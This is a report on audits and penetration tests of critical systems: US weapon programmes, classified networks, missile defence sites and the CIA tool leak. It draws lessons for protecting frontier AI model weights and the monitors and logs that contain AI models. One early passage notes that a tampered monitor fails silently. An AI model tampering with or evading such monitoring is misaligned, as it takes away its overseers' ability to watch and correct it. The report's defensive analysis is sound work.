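# Systems believed secure: what audits of critical systems found, and what that implies for protecting frontier AI

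## What it means to test a belief that a system is secure

Computer security has three conventional aims: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (only authorised people can alter it) and availability (users can get to the information and machines when they need them). Power companies, defence ministries, banks and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence run systems where failing at any of these would be serious. The people in charge often tell regulators, customers or themselves that their systems are secure. Auditors, hired testers and real intruders have repeatedly shown such claims to be wrong.

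When an operator says that nobody can break into a system, we can test the claim by asking what evidence supports it and what would show it to be false. Engineers who have to justify critical software use a format that helps with this. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement about a system that someone can check for truth, and an argument as the reasoning that links the claim to its evidence. An operator who says "we have a firewall, so outsiders cannot get in" has given a claim and some evidence, but no argument. A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to a set of rules, so the argument would have to establish that all traffic passes through the firewall and that the rules cover every case. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018)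 that no set of rules covers every case.

### What the confidence usually rests on

Operators often cite a list of security controls (safeguards such as a password rule, a firewall, encryption or a locked server rack) as evidence that a system is secure. The officials in charge of American weapon programmes did this when GAO interviewed them. Such a list is decent evidence that somebody has thought about security, but much weaker evidence that each control works as installed or that an intruder could not bypass it.

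Governments have another reason to believe a system is secure when it runs on a classified network. Such a network is reserved for secret government information and separate from the public internet, and its users have normally passed a background check. The implied argument is that outsiders cannot get in and that insiders are trustworthy, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Operators of factories, power stations and waterworks usually believe their systems are secure because they are isolated. Computers called industrial control systems run the physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines or reactors, and operators often rely on an air gap, meaning that those computers have no connection to outside networks. GAO, drawing on federal technical guidance, notes that designers originally intended industrial control systems for trusted surroundings, so many have no security controls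 of their own. If a system has no such controls, nothing protects it once something crosses the air gap.

Buyers of specialised equipment tend to trust its design. Sometimes an outside body has certified the product against a standard, and sometimes the manufacturer keeps the workings secret and presents the secrecy as protection. The standard advice in the field is that a system's security should not depend on keeping its mechanism secret. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* traces this rule to Kerckhoffs's principle, named after a nineteenth-century cryptographer. One reason for the rule is that an opponent who takes apart a single unit may learn the secret of all of them. Buyers also depend heavily on the design of a newer product, the secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Using one is called confidential computing.

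Years of operation with no noticed problem are probably the most natural reason to believe a system is secure, but they are a poor reason, because a competent spy tries not to be noticed. GAO reports that the attackers who took personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, in an attack it dates to 2014, were in the agency's networks for at least 14 months.

### Why no observation proves a system secure

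Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why no observation can show that a system will always avoid bad outcomes, although one break-in can show that it won't. The claim covers an indefinite future, so a break-in could still follow any period of trouble-free use. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had used a six-letter lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not establish that the password was safe.

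Operators usually replace the question of whether a system is secure with one they can answer. They draw up a threat model, which states which attackers and attacks a defence should stop and which it leaves out. They then turn the threat model into a list of goals and check the system against it. Anyone with access can observe whether the system meets every goal, but that leaves open whether meeting the goals is enough to make it secure. A single system that met them all and was still compromised, because the attacker did something outside the threat model, is enough to show that it isn't.

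This is why a single case can matter in this subject, even though it doesn't show how common failure is. If a certified or isolated system really did meet its goals and an intruder still got in, the goals were inadequate, and the remedy is to set better ones. If somebody had merely ticked a box for a control that did not work, the system was never in *G*. That failure is evidence against whoever did the checking, and the remedy is better inspection.

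Mathematical proofs of security, which cryptographers use, have the same problem because they start from assumptions about the attacker. If a proof wrongly assumes that no attacker can perform some task, a successful attack will expose the mistake, but Herley points out that no observation will ever reveal that a proof assumes an ability attackers lack.

The same asymmetry limits what auditors can show. No observation can refute the claim "Without this control you are not secure", because that would take a system known to be secure without the control, and nobody can point to one. Herley concludes that recommended safeguards pile up and that evidence never leads anyone to drop one. An auditor's list of missing controls is therefore weaker evidence than a tester's successful break-in. People who say a system is secure and people who say it isn't both do better to limit their claims. For example,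 somebody can check whether it is true that "testers with the resources of a criminal gang tried for six weeks and did not reach the database".

### Who attacks, and what there is to test

A claim that a system is secure is incomplete unless it specifies which attackers the system is secure against. A pharmacy, for example, might keep its strong painkillers in a locked cupboard and its prescription records on a computer in the back room. An assistant with a key and a password is an insider, a person with authorised access who becomes a danger by misusing it or when others exploit it. A thief could trick or threaten an honest assistant. A customer who wanders into the back room while the counter is empty is a near-sider, who has physical access to the system but no authorisation to use it. GAO's example is a visitor touring a Navy ship. A remote attacker has neither authorisation nor physical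 access, and tries to reach the pharmacy's computer over the internet. Good locks on the street door would not protect the pharmacy against the assistant or the remote attacker.

Cybersecurity tests of American weapon systems normally examine four things, which GAO lists as protect, detect, respond and recover. In the pharmacy, protection is the lock on the cupboard and the password on the computer. Detection is the alarm, the evening stock count and the computer's log, which automatically records who signed in and what they opened. When the pharmacist finds boxes missing or a strange entry in the log, the response is to change the lock, cancel a password or call the police. Recovery is being able to fill prescriptions the next morning from replacement stock and a spare copy of the records.

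No system can be completely secure, as GAO puts it, so the other three have to work when protection fails. They can also fail separately, as when a pharmacy's alarm works but staff have learned to ignore it. Turner's *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers* reports a similar warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to operators of industrial equipment that the best logging is useless if an organisation collects the wrong data or does not act properly on the right data.

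### Four kinds of evidence

A compliance review checks that the required controls are documented or present, without trying to defeat them. In the pharmacy, an inspector would read the certificate for the cupboard lock and confirm that there is a lock. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for US federal agencies, write that this kind of examination seldom disturbs a running system, and that some facts, such as how the designers intended the parts to fit together, are available only in documents. They also consider it more likely than hands-on testing to find weaknesses in policy and configuration.

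A belief that a system is secure is least reliable when the system's operators assess it themselves. According to the US Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, MORSECORP, which worked for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 for its security controls in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant, who had no stake in the result and did not need to hack anything, told the company that the real score was −142. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, a law firm's commentary, adds that 78 percent of the required measures were missing. The company corrected its entry in June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena.

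A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, within agreed limits of time and scope. Testers may start outside the organisation's defences, like a remote attacker, or inside them, like an insider or an attacker who has already got past the perimeter. A successful test disproves the claim that nobody can break in, but a failed one shows only that those testers did not break in during the test, under its limits. Scarfone and colleagues note that real attackers can take as long as they need and use disruptive methods that organisations tend to forbid their testers.

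The value of a clean penetration test result depends on what the organisation does to find weaknesses during the rest of the year. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares the test to a doctor's check for high blood pressure, which suggests that the test is meant to find the problems. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a reference entry for software testers, compares it to a financial audit, in which the finance team tracks the money daily and outsiders check whether the team's processes are sound. The audit is the safer comparison because a two-week test cannot replace an operator's own routine for finding weaknesses.

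A red team imitates a particular kind of adversary, often without the defenders being told, and so tests people and procedures as well as machines. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets rules for such exercises at banks and other important firms. Testers use intelligence about the attackers most likely to target the firm, and they act against its live systems with only a small control group inside the firm knowing. The exercise has no pass or fail result. Scarfone and colleagues think that covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security than announced testing, because staff don't behave more carefully than usual. However, a covert team looks for a way in and follows it, leaving most other weaknesses unexamined. The exercise is also expensive enough that the ECB treats one every three years as normal.

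In 2023 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ran an unannounced exercise of this kind against a large federal civilian agency, posing as a foreign state. The defenders did not detect the team during the first phase, which lasted five months according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. A penetration test announced in advance could have found the same weaknesses, but it could not have shown that an intruder might go undetected for that long.

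Unlike an exercise, an investigation after an incident examines what a real attacker did under no rules. It can also identify the safeguard that failed. After the 2017 theft of data on more than 145 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax, it emerged that a fix for the software flaw had been available since March and that the company had not applied it by mid-May. But investigators see only the intrusions that somebody noticed, and they depend on the traces left behind, which a real intruder has every reason to erase. Even in the 2023 exercise, when CISA's team deliberately left the system logs intact so that the defenders could retrace its steps, the agency being tested needed full diagnostics from all its data sources to understand how far the team had gone.

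### A weakness found and a harm done

A system can have a weakness that has caused no harm, as when a pharmacist arrives in the morning to find the back door unlocked but every box in place. GAO defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit and a threat as anything that could exploit it, and says that risk depends on both, together with the consequences. Most audits find vulnerabilities rather than harm. The Justice Department, for example, said that MORSECORP lacked controls and that their absence could have let someone take defence information, but it named no instance of anyone doing so.

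CISA (2025) described another case, at a US critical infrastructure organisation that had invited the agency to find out whether an intruder had been present. The agency and the US Coast Guard carried out a "hunt", a search of a working network for signs of malicious activity. CISA reported that they found no evidence of an intruder but did find several security risks. Either finding could be quoted accurately on its own, the first as reassurance or the second as alarm, but finding no evidence of an intruder does not establish that there was none.

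Red-team results fall between finding a missing control and observing actual harm. Scarfone and colleagues explain that covert testers usually stop at an agreed boundary, such as the point where the next step would cause a certain kind of damage. The exercise then shows that the testers could have caused that damage, which a missing control alone does not show.

### What AI developers have to protect

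These questions are especially pressing for two assets of AI companies, model weights and control infrastructure. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Control infrastructure is the test environments, permissions, logs and monitors that a developer uses to contain and watch its AI models. The American research organisation RAND has already defined security levels for weights, from SL1, which protects against amateur attackers, to SL5, which protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

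When someone copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has the originals, so nothing is missing, as it would be if a pharmacy lost a box of painkillers. The developer also cannot recall the copy. If someone has tampered with a monitor, it reports nothing, which looks the same to the people relying on it as a day when nothing happened.

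## Weapon systems: officials' confidence and the test results

In October 2018 GAO published a study that compared what officials in American weapon programmes believed about the security of their systems with what military testers found when they tried to break into such systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the study. The Department of Defense was then planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons, and computers ran nearly every function of those weapons, from supplying a pilot with oxygen to intercepting a missile.

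### How GAO made the comparison

GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017. The sample covered every military service and included aircraft, ships and communication systems. GAO also interviewed officials at nine programme offices, which manage a weapon's development and purchase. It chose the nine to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to other weapons, so the interviews illustrate officials' views but cannot show how common each view was. GAO also spoke to the services' test organisations, outside experts and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, which helps the department assess threats and vulnerabilities.

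The public version of GAO's report doesn't name the programmes or the tests, and deliberately keeps some examples vague, because weaknesses in particular weapons are secret. Readers therefore can't match a confident official to a failed test, or tell how many systems a phrase like "multiple test teams" covers. Each example comes from a single weapon. The weapons were also still in development, and GAO notes that some of the flaws may have been gone by the time troops received the equipment.

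Even with these limits, the main finding is strong. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing (realistic trials late in development, which inform the decision to field a weapon) had mission-critical vulnerabilities, weaknesses that could stop the weapon from doing its job. Pentagon testers had been reporting similar problems for years. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees these trials, covered more than 40 systems in its 2014 annual report. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, many of the problems stemmed from unnecessary network services, badly installed or outdated software, and weak passwords. DOT&E thought earlier technical testing could have dealt with vulnerabilities it was still finding.

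### What the testers managed to do

In one test that GAO reviewed, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and disrupted the system to see how the operators would react. One team displayed a pop-up message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one of them downloaded 100 gigabytes.

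Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, although it did not stop insiders or near-siders.

The department sorts attackers into four tiers, nascent, limited, moderate and advanced, and the testers used tools and techniques from the first three. GAO describes these as relatively simple, which slightly overstates its case, since a moderate attacker can use custom-made malicious software. But several of the results needed hardly any skill. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default password unchanged, so the testers could look it up on the internet. In some cases, parts of a system shut down when the testers merely scanned it, and one team had to stop its test because of safety concerns.

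A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time it takes to break a password or get into a system is not a useful measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years trying. On that timescale, it makes little difference whether a password lasts a few hours or a few days. GAO kept the nine-second example anyway to show how easy the access had been. The official's point seems right, and it applies equally to a system that takes two days to break into.

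The tests also showed that a control can be present and still fail. One weapon had role-based access, which limits each user to the information and functions their job requires. But the designers had left the system's internal communications unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and use them to bypass the limit. A compliance review could still have correctly recorded that the weapon had role-based access.

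The people responsible already knew about some of the weaknesses. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from a previous assessment, and the team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system again. Programme officials said that they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had put it in place, and they blamed contractor error. Another team used 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. These cases make it harder to assume that, before a weapon reaches troops, developers will fix whatever testers find.

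Operators also often failed to detect the testers. One team worked in a system unnoticed for several weeks. Another was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide, and the operators still did not discover it. On some weapons, software correctly identified the testers' activity as suspicious, but the users didn't know it had. On one weapon, the warning was always red, and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In several tests, the system's logs recorded the testers' activity, but operators did not read them. One system had no written procedure for reviewing logs.

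One test team imitated an attack by rebooting a weapon system's computers, which briefly kept the system from carrying out its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Unreliable software can therefore hide an intruder even from attentive staff, and no list of security controls would reveal this weakness.

When nobody detected an attack, the testers told the operators about it to see how they would respond. In one test, the operators identified the intrusion attempts themselves and took steps to block them, but the testers easily got around those steps. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the weapon after the testers compromised it.

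### Why the officials were confident

Many programme officials based their confidence on their lists of controls, and some had no other evidence. Officials at one defence agency could not point to any test results. Other officials told GAO that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration test results are a better guide than compliance documents. The department's own officials therefore disagreed about how to judge a system's security, and some of them shared GAO's standard.

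A list of controls is an especially doubtful guide to a weapon's security. Several programme officials said that the department developed its controls with ordinary information technology in mind, as RAND had reported in 2015. Its policies allowed programmes to adapt the controls for weapons but did not yet specify how. Software updates show why adapting them is difficult. Officials at one programme said that they were supposed to apply security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months, because a mistake that would be an inconvenience in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft or a missile. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular locations. Operators may have good reasons to delay an update, but the weapon runs with a known weakness until it is installed.

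Several officials also felt that weapons were more secure than other systems and noted that they typically had no direct connection to the internet. GAO responded that attackers can also get in by other routes, including a weapon's radio and radar receivers, and that a weapon may depend on another system, such as an electrical system, that does connect to the internet. Experts and test officials said that programmes had generally not understood all the ways information flows in and out of their weapons, although this might be improving. Later tests supported the concern about receivers, with DOT&E reporting that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions during the 2023 fiscal year.

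Some of the confident officials ran programmes that had never had a cybersecurity test. Some of these programmes were too early in development for one, and others had fielded their weapons before the department put much emphasis on penetration testing. In some cases, people feared that a test would interfere with operations. GAO cautions that an untested system is not necessarily more or less secure than a tested one. Test officials also said that until around 2014 programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments because their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements, and the offices thought they should not be evaluated on it. Many people in the department did not believe that cybersecurity applied to weapons, even though GAO had reported in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems.

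Secrecy probably helped sustain this confidence. The department typically classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher because an adversary could use the information. As a result, designers could repeat a flaw without knowing that testers had already found it in another weapon. Officials who assessed vulnerabilities across the department could not tell one programme about specific weaknesses in another. Officials in charge of one heavily connected weapon said that it was only as secure as its weakest link, but that classification kept them from learning about vulnerabilities in the systems it connected to. Some of the people who operated and defended weapons did not have the clearance to read about the threats to them. An official could therefore be sincere and well informed about their own programme without knowing how often testers were getting into similar ones.

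### The dispute over realism

Some officials whose weapons had been tested doubted the results. At one programme, they said the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. At another, they objected that the testers had asked for design details, and argued that a test is unrealistic if it relies on the programme office to point out problem areas.

The test organisations and the NSA dismissed these objections. They said real adversaries do not face the time limits and tight budgets that testers do. An attacker can spend months studying a target in depth, and giving testers some of what such an attacker would learn lets them simulate a moderate or advanced attacker more closely in the time they have.

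The officials' objection has some merit, because a team that breaks in with the help of a design document has shown what an attacker with that document could do, and not every attacker will have it. Whether the result matters then depends on the threat model. For a major weapon, that surely includes foreign intelligence services, and GAO refers to years of reports about cyber espionage against defence contractors, who hold this kind of information. Access to a design document also does not explain many of the findings, such as operators leaving their logs unread or 19 of 20 known vulnerabilities still being there at the next test.

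The tests were also unrealistic in ways that favoured the weapons. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with a system after outside factors cut its test short. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate networks, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Security concerns kept one team from using classified networks in its attack. Some teams had to simulate a weapon's links to other systems, or work with only a few of those links. The tests generally did not target industrial control systems, which a ship may use to run its engines and put out fires. The tests GAO reviewed also did not look for counterfeit parts.

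GAO thought the known vulnerabilities were likely a fraction of the total because the testing was limited. Teams with only a few days took the easiest way in and left the others unexamined. DOT&E had observed that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities. The tests also left out some kinds of attack, and some weapons had not been tested at all. These facts support GAO's view that there was more to find, but they don't show how much more.

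The testers' skill also limited the tests. *Cyber Assessments*, DOT&E's summary for fiscal year 2019, describes a widening gap between the abilities of the Pentagon's red teams and those of hostile states. The summary drew on nearly 40 assessments with military commands and services and more than 60 operational test events. Pay is one likely cause of the gap. Test officials had told GAO that their experienced staff tended to leave for much higher private-sector salaries, and a 2014 RAND study found that the most capable specialists could earn more than $200,000 a year, well above the department's pay scale. For fiscal year 2022, DOT&E still reported that shortages of people and resources limited its ability to test against red teams acting as a hostile state.

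Programme officials were right that the tests differed from a real attack. The difference they complained about helped the testers, but most of the published differences made the testers' work harder. The testers had more information than some attackers would have, but far less time, freedom and expertise than the most dangerous ones. Neither the officials nor the testers measured the net effect of these differences.

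### What improved after 2018, and what did not

The department began changing its rules before GAO's study came out. From 2014 it issued or updated at least 15 policies, memorandums and guides on the security of weapons. One memorandum required operational tests to portray cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. A 2015 change required new weapons to be able to operate in a degraded cyber environment, and a 2017 instruction made cybersecurity a requirement for every programme. Congress also told the department to evaluate each weapon system's vulnerabilities by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to judge the results, since the new requirements applied mainly to new programmes, which would take years to reach operational testing.

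GAO also worried that the department might declare the work done too soon. In 2017, GAO had reported that the department's Principal Cyber Advisor had closed the task of assessing weapon systems under the department's cyber strategy. GAO recommended new criteria to ensure that such tasks were closed only after they had been carried out.

MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported from DOT&E's account of the 2018 fiscal year that red teams were in some instances finding it harder to break in. However, DOT&E estimated that these improvements were not outpacing the growing abilities of foreign adversaries, so the systems were not necessarily safer.

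In a March 2021 follow-up on five weapon programmes, GAO found that they had carried out or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier programmes had, and that officials had better access to expertise and more guidance. But three of the five contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them, and some programmes added only vague ones later. The department warned in its own guidance, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." A contract therefore needs to define the security requirement, the test for accepting or rejecting the work, and how the government will check it.

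Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on how to write such contracts. GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps produce their own. The Army did so in March 2022. A month later, the Navy reissued its purchasing rules with a new part on cybersecurity, but the rules did not cover contracts. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish the guidance for both services by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

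The rules on testing have since become stronger. In June 2025 the department published a new guidebook on cyber testing during development, and in February 2026 it published a manual on the same subject. Its office for developmental testing, DTE&A, now tells programmes to use the results of government cyber tests when they assess their security controls. If programmes follow this, they would consider how a control performed in tests as well as whether it is listed.

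Many programmes still test late, though. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant stage of development. Among faster-track programmes, which the department means to complete within five years, 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them before moving on, a slightly smaller share than the previous year's 3 of 12. Several other programmes had tested or planned to test later than the guidance in force at the time recommended.

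The B-52 bomber's engine replacement programme, for example, plans to hold two key cybersecurity tests after production starts, although the guidance recommended holding them during development. Late testing leaves less time and money to fix what the testers find. Officials defended their overall production strategy as a balance between risk and urgency, and pointed to extensive laboratory testing and to the 18 months of flight testing due before work on the first production aircraft begins. This testing may well find engineering problems early, but it does not replace the cybersecurity tests.

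The department has also turned towards zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every attempt to gain access, even by users and devices already inside the network. DOT&E wrote in its report for fiscal year 2022 that years of its own assessments supported the assumption behind zero trust, that adversaries have already breached the department's networks. It thought that even partial use of the approach, with well-trained defenders, could help commands carry out critical missions during an attack. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense (2025), the department aims to establish zero trust for weapons by 2035 and is working on scorecards to rate their cybersecurity.

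GAO found in 2026 that more weapon programmes were using zero trust principles than a year earlier, but that most had no strategy for doing so. Some of the reasons were administrative, such as a programme having begun before the requirement existed. Another reason was that a programme had no network connectivity, which is similar to what officials told GAO in 2018 when explaining why they felt secure. This may be a good reason for a particular weapon, but the earlier tests suggest that the weapon's other connections should be checked before the reason is accepted.

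The most recent overall results are in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. It judged four of the others not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. The rise from 30 to 50 percent may not reflect a real improvement, because twelve systems is a small sample. If two of the six had failed, the share would have been one third. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and gunfire, so the figures do not measure cybersecurity alone. In 10 of the 28 evaluations it published that year, DOT&E lacked the data to fully judge at least one aspect of the system's performance.

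Several of the testing limits that GAO described in 2018 remained. DOT&E rated the testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limitations it listed included networks and subsystems that cyber testers were still not allowed to test. It also called for more trained cyber testers and red teams because demand for cyber testing was growing.

DOT&E has had fewer people to oversee the tests since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a report in which GAO found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Some remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in areas of warfare where they lacked expertise. GAO was concerned that troops could receive weapons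 with undocumented shortfalls.

In July 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the Over-The-Horizon Weapon System, a missile system that the Navy already uses on some of its ships. It will therefore not assess how well the system would survive a cyberattack, or provide an independent check on the Navy's own operational testing, which the Navy intends to finish in the 2027 fiscal year. The staff cuts may be unrelated to this decision, since DOT&E reviewed its whole list of programmes that year against criteria such as cost and military importance.

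Outsiders can see only part of what the testers find. For example, DOT&E put its cybersecurity findings on the MQ-4C surveillance drone and a new Navy radar-jamming system in classified reports, and said publicly only that it had assessed the two systems. The department has also removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, saying this would strengthen operational security. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found that the reports were still on the site and posted its own links to them.

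## Classified networks and the people cleared to use them

The US Department of Defense's main classified networks are SIPRNet, for secret information, and JWICS, for top secret information. Both have very few connections to the public internet, and only people with a security clearance may use them. Until 2008 the department's leaders thought this was enough. "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said in 2010, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*.

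### The 2008 infection

*Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) describes an incident that the department had previously kept secret. Someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and malicious code on the drive got onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through both classified and unclassified systems. In his talk, Lynn added that the drive had been carrying data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones. The networks were separate, but people who worked with both moved files across by hand. A background check on the person holding the drive could not reveal the malicious code on it.

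The code, known as agent.btz, was not especially dangerous. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) identifies it as a variant of a three-year-old worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The security company Symantec had put that worm in its lowest risk category in 2007. Even so, the military's effort to remove agent.btz, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work.

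One reason for the delay was that the department did not know what it owned. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers of each kind were on the network and how they were configured, and could not get an answer in over a month. Without that information, the department could not vouch for the network's security. The question was hard to answer because the military's communications system was so large, with 15,000 networks and seven million devices by Lynn's count.

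Lynn, the deputy secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency for the code. Some of the people who had cleaned it up were less sure. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that investigators had never established who was responsible, despite months of forensic work. Shachtman also asked Lynn why a spy service would launch such a feeble attack. Lynn repeated that the code "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" and declined to discuss the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Lynn was also promoting a new defence strategy, which a foreign attack would help to justify.

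Lynn conceded that agent.btz was not the most capable threat, but argued that this strengthened his case for a new approach, since even something so modest could compromise the department's networks. He was right, whoever wrote the code. If an ordinary worm reached the classified networks by accident, with no spy service involved, the belief that those networks were secure looks even less justified.

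It is less clear how much harm the worm did. Lynn called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever, and wrote that the code had set up a position from which data could be sent to servers under foreign control. An officer who took part in the clean-up said it was unclear whether any information had got out. Shachtman notes that the classified networks had so few links to the internet that an intruder would have struggled to use the worm, or even to learn that it had arrived. This separation probably limited the damage, although it did not keep the worm out.

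The Pentagon banned thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010. It also sped up installation of threat-detection software on individual computers, and made security training and software updates mandatory. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the department to merge its cyber task forces into US Cyber Command, which began work in May 2010. According to Shachtman, military leaders had been considering a merger before the infection, but the clean-up gave the idea a strong push.

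Lynn's strategy also no longer relied on the network boundary to keep every intruder out. He estimated, very roughly, that routine updates and perimeter defences would stop about 80 percent of attacks. Some of the rest would get through, so the department would have to hunt for intruders inside its own networks.

### Missile defence data ten years later

In December 2018 the Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System Technical Information*. The missile defense system tracks and shoots down incoming missiles, and an enemy with its technical details might learn how to get a missile past it. The auditors visited 5 of the 104 sites that handled this information and looked only at classified networks.

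The auditors found gaps in basic safeguards. Staff were supposed to log in with multifactor authentication, which requires something the user knows and a second proof of identity, such as a card. New employees could use only a password for a short time while they waited for a card. At three of the five sites, some people had kept using only a password, in one case for seven years. One site had never set up its network to require the second proof.

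Administrators at three sites had not fixed known software flaws, including one that had been public since 1990. Officials at one site had not installed any system to detect or block intruders on their classified network. They said they had asked for one almost a year earlier and that their superiors had not approved the request.

The auditors also found unlocked server racks at two sites, including one rack with a sign saying to keep it locked at all times. Elsewhere they found gaps in camera coverage, and staff did not challenge auditors who walked in without the right badge. Some administrators gave people access to the data without a written reason for needing it.

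Removable drives were a problem again. Three sites did not consistently encrypt the missile defence data that staff copied onto them, so anyone who found or stole an unencrypted drive could have read it. Officials blamed old equipment and a lack of money for encryption software. Some of these explanations are reasonable, since a site manager cannot always replace an old system, but they do not explain why managers let staff keep copying the data in the meantime. The auditors in 2018 were concerned about data leaving classified networks on these drives, whereas after 2008 the department had worried mainly about what the drives might bring in.

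The Inspector General attributed the failures to officials not verifying that the controls they were responsible for were in place and working. GAO had found two months earlier that weapon programme officials' confidence in their systems rested on the same lack of checking. The rules were mostly sound. Someone at each site could have found much of what the auditors found by trying the doors and going through the list of accounts.

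The officials responsible did not comment on the draft report, so the Inspector General published the recommendations as unresolved and asked again for a response. The public version redacts a good deal, including which sites had which failings. Because the auditors chose the five sites themselves, their findings cannot show how common the problems were at the other 99. The auditors did not report that anyone had stolen missile defence data through these gaps.

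A companion audit that the Inspector General published earlier in 2018, *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations*, covered seven companies that held technical information about the same missile defence system, and it included unclassified networks. The contractors also had not consistently required multifactor authentication or dealt with known weaknesses. The information could therefore be stolen from a contractor even if the department secured all its own sites.

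### How the CIA lost its hacking tools

An insider at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used the kind of openings that the missile defence auditors had found. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, began to release material about the CIA's software for breaking into computers and phones. The material came from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, whose staff built these tools and were presumably among the government's best judges of how a network can fail.

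A CIA task force investigated and reported that October. Senator Ron Wyden released a partly blacked-out version in June 2020, after prosecutors had used it as evidence in a criminal trial. The task force called the centre's everyday security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords. The centre did not restrict access to most of its sensitive tools to the people who worked on them, and users could open old material indefinitely. It had no effective controls on removable drives, almost a decade after Operation Buckshot Yankee.

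The task force concluded that a CIA employee had taken the material in the spring of 2016. It estimated the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because the network did not monitor what its users did and its servers kept poor records. The agency knew what WikiLeaks had published but could not determine what else the employee had taken.

For the same reason, the CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that if the thief had instead given the material to a foreign government that kept quiet, the agency might still have been unaware of the theft.

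The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the final versions of the tools. The centre had kept those in a better-protected folder, and the restrictions on access seem to have worked.

The task force mostly blamed the centre's priorities. The centre had put building tools ahead of protecting them, in a culture that prized creativity and collaboration. Like other operational units, it ran its own systems outside the control of the CIA's main information technology staff so that it could work faster, and it largely decided for itself how strictly to police them. No single official was responsible for the security of every system. The agency had also been slow to adopt safeguards that it knew it needed after earlier leaks from other parts of the government.

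Congress had exempted the intelligence agencies from cybersecurity requirements that bind civilian agencies because it expected organisations with such valuable secrets to do more than the minimum. Wyden called the exemption a mistake. One report on one unit doesn't show that the other agencies were as careless, but it does undermine the assumption that an organisation will protect a system well because its contents are valuable or its staff are experts.

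The missing records also complicated the prosecution of Joshua Schulte, a former programmer at the centre. His lawyers used the task force's findings to argue that security was so poor that many others could have taken the files. In March 2020 the jury could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered offences involving images of child sexual abuse.

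### What colleagues saw and did not report

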